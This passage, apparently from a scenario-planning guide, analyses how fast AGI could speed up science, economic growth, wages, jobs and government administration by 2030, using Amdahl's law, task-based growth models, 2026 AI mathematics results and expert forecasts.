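A simple formula helps to set those speeds. Let b be the share of a project's time that AI can't shorten, and suppose that everything else goes k times faster. The whole project then goes

1 / (b + (1 − b)/k)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time AI cannot shorten (b) | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | If the rest goes 100 times faster | If the rest takes no time |
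|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The speed-up can never exceed 1/b, however good the AI is, so a project can go ten times faster only if b is below 0.1. If b is 0.4, replacing an AI that thinks 100 times faster with one that thinks 1,000 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 2.46 to 2.50.

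The formula describes a single project with sequential steps. A laboratory can also run more projects at once if it has the money, staff and equipment, and it can pick better ones. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI halved the number of candidates needed for each success, twice as many drugs could reach patients each year, even if each took as long as before. A scenario writer should therefore treat how soon the first results arrive separately from how many arrive each year.

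### Field by field

The shares below are illustrations, not measurements. Each row assumes that AI does everything else 100 times faster.

| Project | Usual length | Time AI cannot shorten | b | Speed-up | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof that a computer can check | 2 years | 2 weeks | 0.02 | 34 times | 3 weeks |
| New battery material | 5 years | 2 years | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 2 years |
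| New drug | 12 years | 8 years | 0.67 | 1.5 times | 8 years |
| Particle collider or planetary probe | 20 years | 18 years | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 18 years |

Mathematics and theoretical computer science come close to the ideal case. Researchers in these fields need no laboratory, and Lean can check their formal proofs. Software for human users takes longer to develop, because developers still need to find out whether it works for those users.

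Speeds vary much more in materials science and chemistry. A chemist can test some catalysts in an afternoon, but builders conventionally measure the strength of concrete after 28 days, and a bridge coating has to last for decades. A successful sample may still fail when a company tries to make it by the tonne, so somebody has to build a pilot plant. A team should choose a product before it estimates the field's speed.

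Testing in people usually takes the most time in drug development. Doctors have to wait for a drug to work and for side effects to appear, and a trial of a treatment meant to prevent heart attacks needs enough patients who would otherwise have had one. Hospitals also spend part of the eight years in the table recruiting patients, negotiating contracts and preparing documents for regulators, and AI could shorten much of that. If AI also sped up half of the eight years 100-fold, b would fall to one-third and the drug would arrive in about four years.

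Progress in other fields is limited by the time it takes to build instruments and the time natural processes take. A collider takes years to build, a probe takes years to reach the outer planets, and a study of how childhood diet affects old age takes a lifetime. AI can still help by finding new results in old data, which may be the main source of progress in these fields during a short scenario.

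### Ways to shrink the bottleneck

Because thinking faster soon stops helping, the largest gains come from shortening the fixed steps. If those steps take 40% of the original time (b = 0.4) and thinking becomes 100 times faster (k = 100), halving the time they take raises the overall speed-up from 2.5 to 4.9 times.

Simulation is the best-supported way to carry the speed-up into other sciences. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. They say this might have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. They also expect simulation to replace physical experiments in parts of materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. But AlphaFold learned from decades of measured protein structures, and most fields have no comparable data. Finding a protein's shape is also only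 an early step towards a medicine, so even a huge speed-up there would not make clinical trials faster.

Automated laboratories could run experiments around the clock, though the record so far is mixed. In 2023, scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory had made about 40 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The robots had made samples faster, but the automated analysis had misidentified them. Laboratories also need robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks, and in early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

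Better choice of experiments would help every field, since a project that needs three rounds of testing instead of ten avoids most of the waiting. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (January 2026) lists deciding which experiments are most promising among the bottlenecks that AI is already helping with, though the company is describing its own product. By contrast, METR found in November that its staff could use none of the models' designs for new AI tests, and choosing an experiment in biology requires similar judgement.

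Governments can also change the rules. British regulators authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough cases. A drug for a slow disease would have only the first two advantages. If scenarios leave out new government action, as the British ones do, their writers can't assume that the home regulator rewrites its rules, so they have to keep b for medicine high or rely on approvals abroad.

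### A year of results in mathematics

The results of 2026 offer a first test of how fast AI can move when b is small. In February, OpenAI was still testing an internal model on ten research-level problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May, it announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture about a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 on distances between points in the plane (OpenAI, 2026).

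In the summer, a version of OpenAI's next model solved or advanced ten more long-open problems. According to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its customer prices. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had tried other major problems without success.

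In September, an OpenAI model solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, as Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company states in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that the model had received about 4,000 problems and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The Navier–Stokes solution had taken a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars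 of computing.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 are only 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because only about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant.

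Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it attempted. Publishing the rest would be useful because only the full list could show whether the model fails mainly on harder problems or on particular kinds.

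### A theorem with no faster program

Later in October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each. With n variables, trying every choice takes about 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, any method must take exponential time, roughly 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero.

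OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that take less time than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. The abstract of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model discovered the result and that a formal version exists in Lean. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI announced its own refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model had found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day.

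Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, so the refutation matters a great deal to theorists, but it has no direct practical use yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the faster of the algorithm's two versions does better than trying every choice only on inputs with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so on any input that fits in a computer, the new algorithm is an exhaustive search.

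Theorists may still find practical applications. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ryan Williams of MIT says computing could become much more efficient in many settings, but Russell Impagliazzo, who first proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expects almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately.

### People as the new bottleneck

Even when a proof passes in Lean, somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the paper's statement, which is usually far less work than checking the proof. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains this limit in connection with Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Szeider checked the formal statement of OpenAI's refutation and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still enough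 to refute the hypothesis.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he did not yet understand November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The work with Claude on that proof had produced more than 250,000 pages.

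This could slow mathematics down again. Suppose a problem used to take two years to solve, and other researchers then needed six months to understand the answer before they could build on it. If AI speeds up only the solving, b is 0.2 and the field can move at most five times faster. The limit disappears if AI systems build directly on each other's checked proofs, but people would then understand less and less of the subject. Impagliazzo expects AI to take over most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain the results, perhaps only until the following year.

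### From proofs to laboratories

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's ability in mathematics could speed up medicine and engineering. The results support part of this, because they show that k, the speed of the thinking, can become very large on hard and original problems. Much of physics and engineering involves such mathematical work, but the results contain almost no information about b.

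The way OpenAI's model succeeded may not work in other sciences either. A 9% success rate is excellent in mathematics because a failed attempt only uses some computing time and a computer can recognise many of the successes. If a model proposed 4,000 drugs and 9% of them worked, doctors would have to test them to tell the 360 or so useful medicines from the more than 3,600 failures. The long wait for each test result also makes it hard to train AI on such work.

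There is much less public evidence in 2026 of AI speeding up laboratory science. OpenAI's three discoveries of late October were in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics, and none needed a new experiment. The physics result is a proof that certain quantum field theories exist mathematically. One of these theories describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists have used it for decades. The Government Office for Science lists faster breakthroughs in health and energy among the things AI could deliver by 2030, but this is a possibility rather than something laboratories have already shown.

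A transform scenario for 2030 can therefore assume very fast progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and perhaps a doubling of speed in the parts of materials science where tests are short. But a drug that AI designs in 2028 will probably still be in trials at the end of 2030, so any new treatments in the scenario should come from candidates that were already in trials by 2026 or from new uses of approved drugs. By then, laboratories might have far more promising candidates than hospitals can test. If the number of candidates entering trials rises sharply while the time from first human dose to approval stays the same, the assumption of a high b was right. If that time falls by half, the scenario was too cautious about medicine.

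## Working out the effect on growth, wages and jobs

Capable AI changes the economy only by changing how people and machines do their work. To turn a level of capability into figures for growth and wages, a planning team has to decide what share of that work AI improves and by how much, how much the unimproved work limits the overall gains, and how many years firms need to adopt the technology.

### From tasks to output

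Economists often treat an economy as a list of tasks, from drafting contracts to laying bricks. If AI makes some of them more productive, total output rises by the factor

(Σ s·a^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is a task's share of output, a is the factor by which its productivity is multiplied, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. At σ = 1, where the formula divides by zero, output is multiplied by the product of a^s over all tasks.

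Suppose that tasks worth 60% of output become ten times as productive and the rest do not change. At σ = 2, the factor is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 = 6.4. The growth rates in the table are in addition to any growth that would have happened anyway.

| Elasticity (σ) | Rise in output | Extra growth a year, if spread over ten years | Rise in output if the improved tasks cost nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.2 times | 8% | 2.5 times |
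| 0.5 | 2.9 times | 11% | 6.3 times |
| 1 | 4.0 times | 15% | No limit |
| 2 | 6.4 times | 20% | No limit |

With a low elasticity, each further improvement in AI matters less than the one before. Spending shifts towards the tasks that AI has not improved, because they are now relatively expensive but still needed. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold productivity gain reduces the improved tasks' share of spending from 60% to 32%. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates that making machines used in research 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% times their share of research spending. The same rule applies here, so a 1% improvement adds 0.6% to output before the tenfold gain and 0.32% after it.

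In the formula, output rises to a higher level and growth then returns to its old rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) note that many innovations work like this, with an effect that fades once the market is saturated. They expect longer-lasting effects from technologies that keep improving and lead to further inventions, or that make research more efficient.

The formula also assumes that the people and equipment AI replaces move to other tasks and do them equally well. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, leave out this movement when they estimate the effect of AI doing all cognitive work, a third of American GDP, with unlimited productivity. At σ = 0.3, they find that output rises by only 18%. If the freed third of the economy's resources moved to the other tasks, output from those tasks would grow by half and total output would rise by about 78%. Most of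 the gain therefore depends on whether displaced accountants and programmers find other useful work, which a scenario writer has to decide anyway when describing jobs.

### Why wages rise and then fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more tasks. Firms can use either people or machines for those tasks but still need people for the rest.

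Automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger while machines are plentiful and many tasks still require people. Once few such tasks remain, some people have to compete directly with machines, and wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

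With σ = 0.5 and the number of workers set to 1, output and wages are

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²) and w = (1 − Φ)² · Y² / A

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and A is general productivity. These formulas hold until Φ reaches K/(1 + K). Beyond that point, output is A·(K + 1) and the wage is A. The table uses the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose to match today's division of income (Φ = 0.608, K = 4.6, A = 0.5) and sets initial output and wages to 100.

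| Tasks machines can do | Output, same capital | Wage, same capital | Output, ten times the capital | Wage, ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 145 | 209 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 233 | 317 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 434 | 490 |
| 90% | 131 | 36 | 848 | 468 |
| 100% | 131 | 36 | 1,100 | 36 |

If capital stays fixed as automation advances, wages fall from the start and output soon stops rising. With ten times the capital, the economy can automate 80% of tasks and pay almost five times the original wage. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment. But once machines can do every task, wages fall to 36% of their starting level however much capital there is, and productivity (A) would have to rise 2.8-fold to restore them.

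Their simulations quantify Korinek's three scenarios and add a fourth. Under business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse shortly before full automation. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but the hardest ones remain. Wages collapse there too, but recover from about year nine, when investment has caught up.

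Living standards do not necessarily fall with wages in the model, because households own the capital and share in its returns. In a real country, many people own very little. Society may reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even when machines could do them, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. Scarce land or minerals would hurt wages. When Korinek and Suh give such resources a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

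### Labour that can be built

In the same model, economic growth settles at 18% a year after full automation. Today, a firm that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to work with them, so each additional machine adds less output. If machines can do any job, buying more of them also adds to the labour force, so this shortage never arises and firms can keep reinvesting what they earn in machines that produce more output.

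The growth rate after full automation is about i·A − δ, where i is the share of output that people reinvest and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. With A at 0.5 and δ at 10%, people would have to reinvest 56% of output for the economy to grow 18% a year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people reinvest 20% in today's economy. If people reinvested 30%, growth would be 5%, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. The households in Korinek and Suh's model choose to save so much because machines earn an exceptional return, but voters and governments may prefer to spend more and reinvest less.

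Growth accelerates further if AI also does research, because A then rises as well. If A doubled and people still reinvested 30%, growth would go from 5% to 20%. In theory, this feedback can make growth speed up without end. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that, if someone develops AI able to replace human labour broadly, the chance of growth far above recent trends by 2100 is about 50%.

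Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts these mechanisms into a model that anyone can run online. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which together increase effective computing power. This lets AI do a larger share of tasks, with more digital workers on each one. Output rises as a result and funds further investment. Users can change the assumptions about how well AI replaces people, how hard it is to build data centres quickly, and how much computing power full automation requires.

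GATE assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time. It therefore estimates the pace of AI investment that would best serve that goal, which may be much faster than companies and lenders would choose. In the standard version, the planner also knows in advance how much computing power automation needs. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about this, which Epoch AI expects would reduce investment. The model leaves out shortages of training data and the invention of new kinds of tasks. It also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, and this omission makes growth look slower.

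GATE can model two extremes for jobs, in which displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. Running both gives a team a range for employment. GATE's growth figures are best used as an upper bound on what the chosen technology would allow.

### Weak links

Growth economists' strongest objection is that a few tasks AI can't do could hold back the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links, and their examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks always needed people, and the output of those tasks stayed the same, as Jones and Tonetti assume, unlimited productivity in the other 95% would raise total output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which is 0.5% a year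 by their estimate.

Using American data since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the old ones, private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. The share of tasks that AI takes over therefore matters much more than how well it does each one. This figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated and when.

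They then simulate the future at two speeds. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, while the American economy grew by only 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025.

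*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor blog, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come much earlier than in either simulation. The disagreement is over whether AI is just another specialised machine. Combine harvesters and spreadsheets left most tasks to people, so historical data can't show how a machine that can learn almost any job would affect weak links. An AI that matches people at cognitive work could also help design robots for the remaining physical tasks. But a scenario that ends in 2030 leaves little time to build the millions of robots needed.

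Weak links may limit growth without limiting the dangers. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link in a chain can do great damage, for example if someone uses an AI that is superhuman at software to attack the financial system. A transform scenario can therefore include a serious crisis before much growth.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects even less from AI over the next decade. Karger and colleagues report his estimate as about 0.07 percentage points a year of extra total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital), or 0.7% over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI can profitably do by the average saving on each, and finds that most of these tasks are of low value or that AI can't yet do them reliably. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor*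 (2026) adds that he separates easy-to-learn tasks, where success can be checked objectively, from hard-to-learn ones that depend on judgement and context. This distinction fits METR's tests, where AI is still weakest at judgement.

The method is sound for small changes, but the result depends heavily on what the AI is assumed to be able to do. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to new experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. In these experiments, each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by 8%. If that continued for ten years, tasks would take less than half as long as now. The estimated productivity gain is 20%, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's estimate. The calculation assumes that firms will use AI wherever it is cheaper than a professional, and that results from short experiments carry over to whole jobs.

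Neither figure describes an economy with AGI. Acemoglu's estimate is a useful warning for a scenario in which AI remains a tool for a minority of tasks, but planners can't use it to test a scenario in which AI can do most tasks.

### How fast firms adopt it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that even if AI methods improve quickly, useful products take longer to develop, and organisations take longer still to adapt their habits and rules to them, as happened with electrification. The delay would be longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

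The time firms take to realise the gain affects growth as much as the elasticity does. The next table varies that time in the earlier example of a tenfold gain in tasks worth 60% of output.

| Years until firms realise the full gain | Extra growth a year, σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 24% | 32% | 45% |
| 10 | 8% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| 20 | 4% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
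| 30 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

At electrification's pace, the same technology that could double output in a few years looks like an unusually good generation for the economy.

The best reply is that an AI that matches engineers and managers could plan much of its own introduction, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factory. It could connect old computer systems, rewrite procedures and train staff. If it works like a remote employee, a firm may need to reorganise very little before using it. New firms could also organise around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

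This would shorten delays caused by a lack of skilled labour, but other delays come from people's decisions. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise a workshop the International Monetary Fund held in December 2025. Participants noted that the price of using some leading models had fallen by more than 99%, and blamed slow adoption largely on uncertain regulation, compliance costs, organisational inertia and lack of trust. A better AI could draft the application for a medical licence in minutes, but the regulator would still have to approve it. Power stations and data centres also take years to build.

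On the second day, workshop participants tested how much the pace of adoption matters. They assumed rapid progress in AI capability over five years and compared two paths of adoption. In the baseline, regulation, infrastructure and organisational problems make adoption uneven. In "runaway diffusion", automation spreads quickly through services and industry, and more of the job losses come early. Participants expected potentially large productivity gains on both paths, with advanced economies better placed to benefit. This design suits a transform scenario because it isolates the assumption of rapid adoption, which the history of technology gives the most reason to doubt.

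### Which jobs lose pay and which disappear

Counting the tasks that AI can do does not show what will happen to an occupation. Barhoumi and colleagues describe research by David Autor and Neil Thompson that distinguishes automation of the expert part of a job from automation of the routine part. Satellite navigation removed the expert part of taxi driving, which was knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, so employment rose while wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software removes routine work and leaves the harder editing, so there are fewer proofreaders but they earn more.

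A scenario that specifies only that AI affects lawyers or nurses therefore leaves out the most important detail, which is the tasks AI takes over. If AI takes over legal research and judgement, many more people might offer legal advice for less money. If it takes over only filing and formatting, the profession might become smaller and better paid.

Early evidence on employment is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Wages in those occupations rose, which suggests that firms were keeping fewer, more experienced people. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI. A 2026 study by Davis found that employment in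 highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the American economy since late 2022, but wages in those sectors had not fallen.

The productivity data are no clearer. In June 2026, Baily and colleagues still described generative AI's effect on labour productivity as uncertain. Most of these data reflect systems much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to what AGI would do. But they are evidence against a very short delay between advances in AI and economic transformation, because AI improved enormously over the same years without clearly affecting the economy as a whole.

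### What interest rates can show

Financial markets might reveal an expected boom before it appears in the statistics. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer will want to borrow and spend now. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. The same should happen if people expect AI to kill everyone, since there would be no point in saving. In the standard formula, the real interest rate is

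r = ρ + η·g

where g is expected growth, ρ measures impatience and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With η = 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate. Even if the boom began only after 20 years, average growth over 30 years would rise by 2.7 points and the 30-year rate by more than five.

AGI rapidly transforming an economy would have no precedent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that long-term interest rates may be low either because transformative AI is decades away or because markets are badly wrong about it. Barhoumi and colleagues also find little sign in 2026 that markets expect extremely rapid growth soon.

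But newer research has weakened the test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier date for AGI. Investors seem to react to progress in AI, but yields moved in the opposite direction to what the simple theory predicts.

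In that theory, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations compatible with a boom. The gains might go to rich households that save most of their income, or faster growth might make government debt safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right. Blockworks, a financial newsletter, describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions. In one, a race to own AI drives interest rates up, while in the other the risk-free rate falls almost to zero as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against a transform scenario than they seemed in 2023.

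### Economists' forecasts for rapid progress

Karger and colleagues tested expert opinion most directly, by asking people to forecast the American economy assuming rapid AI progress. In this "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, though firms may not yet have adopted it. The sample was 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

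| Group | Growth a year, 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | Growth a year, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | Range for 2045–2049 | Adults in the labour force in 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54.0% |
| Expert forecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

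The range runs from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast. Without assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of 2.5% in both periods, and they gave the rapid scenario only a 14% probability. About 62.6% of adults were in the labour force in 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the forecast fall to 55%, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mainly to an ageing population.

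The forecasts for the 2040s are the most surprising, since AI would by then have outperformed people for some 15 years. The economists' figures imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than without rapid progress. That is close to the 18% gain that Jones and Tonetti calculate for unlimited cognitive automation when displaced workers add nothing elsewhere, and far below Korinek and Suh's annual growth of 18%. In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing and shortages of energy and chips, and some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

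Part of the gap may arise because people are imagining different technologies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide spread of published growth estimates largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not. But the survey suggests a deeper disagreement, because all respondents had to assume the same AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Different views of how fast AI would improve mattered less, so news of better models will not settle the disagreement.

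The economists' views on adoption deserve weight because they have studied it in many earlier technologies. But they have no comparable evidence about a technology that can replace the people who adopt it. A team should treat growth of 3% to 4% as a serious version of the transform scenario, and also include a version with faster growth.

### Choosing figures for 2030

Suppose that AGI arrives at the start of 2029, that it makes tasks worth 60% of output ten times as productive, and that σ is 0.5. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For the table, suppose also that adoption follows this pattern as it rises from 5% to 95% of firms, and that each additional percentage point raises output by the same proportion.

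| | Adoption takes 10 years | Adoption takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra growth in 2029 | 4% | 1% |
| Extra growth in 2030 | 7% | 1% |
| Extra growth in 2033 | 18% | 2% |
| Firms using AGI at the end of 2030 | 15% | 7% |

With ordinary growth of 2%, the economy grows by a little over 3% in 2030 if adoption is slow, which is close to what the surveyed economists expect. If adoption is fast, it grows by about 9%, and most of the boom comes after the scenario ends.

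A scenario's figures for jobs have to be consistent with its figures for adoption and growth. On the ten-year path, about 10% of firms adopt AGI during 2029 and 2030. If those firms need 90% less labour for 60% of their work, they displace about 5% of all workers, enough to raise unemployment as much as a severe recession would if none of them finds another job. On the thirty-year path, they displace only about 1%. The British Take-Off scenario combines unemployment above recession levels with growth like that of the post-war boom, which was about 4% a year in the United States. This combination would be hard to explain if adoption were slow, but it is possible if adoption is fast and most displaced workers remain idle, because the economy then loses much of the gain from moving them to other tasks.

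If a team's scenario has wages falling too early, the team will see actual pay keep up with accelerating output, because human work is still scarce. If pay falls behind while output barely grows, AI is replacing people faster than firms are investing in new capital, as in the fixed-capital columns of the wage table.

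## Putting government into the scenario

In a transform scenario, a government uses AI, comes under strain, and can change how AI develops. Scenarios should treat these roles separately because a government can act quickly in one and slowly in another. For example, a state could take over its leading AI laboratory within weeks while its benefits office still needed months to settle a disputed claim.

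### What administration needs before it can speed up

Much of the "reinvented government" in EY's transform scenario consists of analysis and drafting, which AI already does well. Speeding up decisions is harder because an agency has to buy the system, obtain the right data and have legal authority to let AI decide. It also needs a way for people to appeal and somebody who answers for mistakes.

Just buying an AI system can take a government longer than a generation of AI lasts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the auditors that ordinary contracts can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four to five months, the systems on sale at the end of those two years could complete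 tasks about 30 to 60 times as long as the systems on sale at the start could.

Agencies can save time by ordering through an existing contract. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It announced in February 2026 that it was ending the agreement with Anthropic, after the president told agencies to stop using the company's products. Ordering this way can also leave agencies with less control. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract for a planning tool and could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. FEMA also could not share with state governments the results of another system, which assesses disaster damage, because it had not bought the necessary data rights.

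Government funding also changes slowly. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), American agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. If AGI arrives at the start of 2029, the first ordinary budget that agencies begin after its arrival takes effect in October 2030, three months before a 2030 scenario ends. Congress can vote emergency money sooner, but scenario writers who rely on this should state the assumption.

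In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe how "artificial bureaucrats" might fill whole roles if agencies cleared these hurdles. To prepare a policy recommendation, one AI agent might review licensing rules while another checked case law and a third contacted outsiders for data. A human administrator would then approve or reject the result.

The same paper contains a warning about such plans. A tax department tried a model that identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the model's findings, a problem that a more capable model would not have fixed.

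Accountability is harder to provide than a process. Nobody can punish an AI as they could an official. If many agencies use the same model, one flaw can harm people in all of them at once. Bullock and his co-authors think that organisations could answer for their AI agents much as they now answer for their staff. This works only if a named official has the time and knowledge to notice that the AI is wrong.

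### Steps that the law keeps slow

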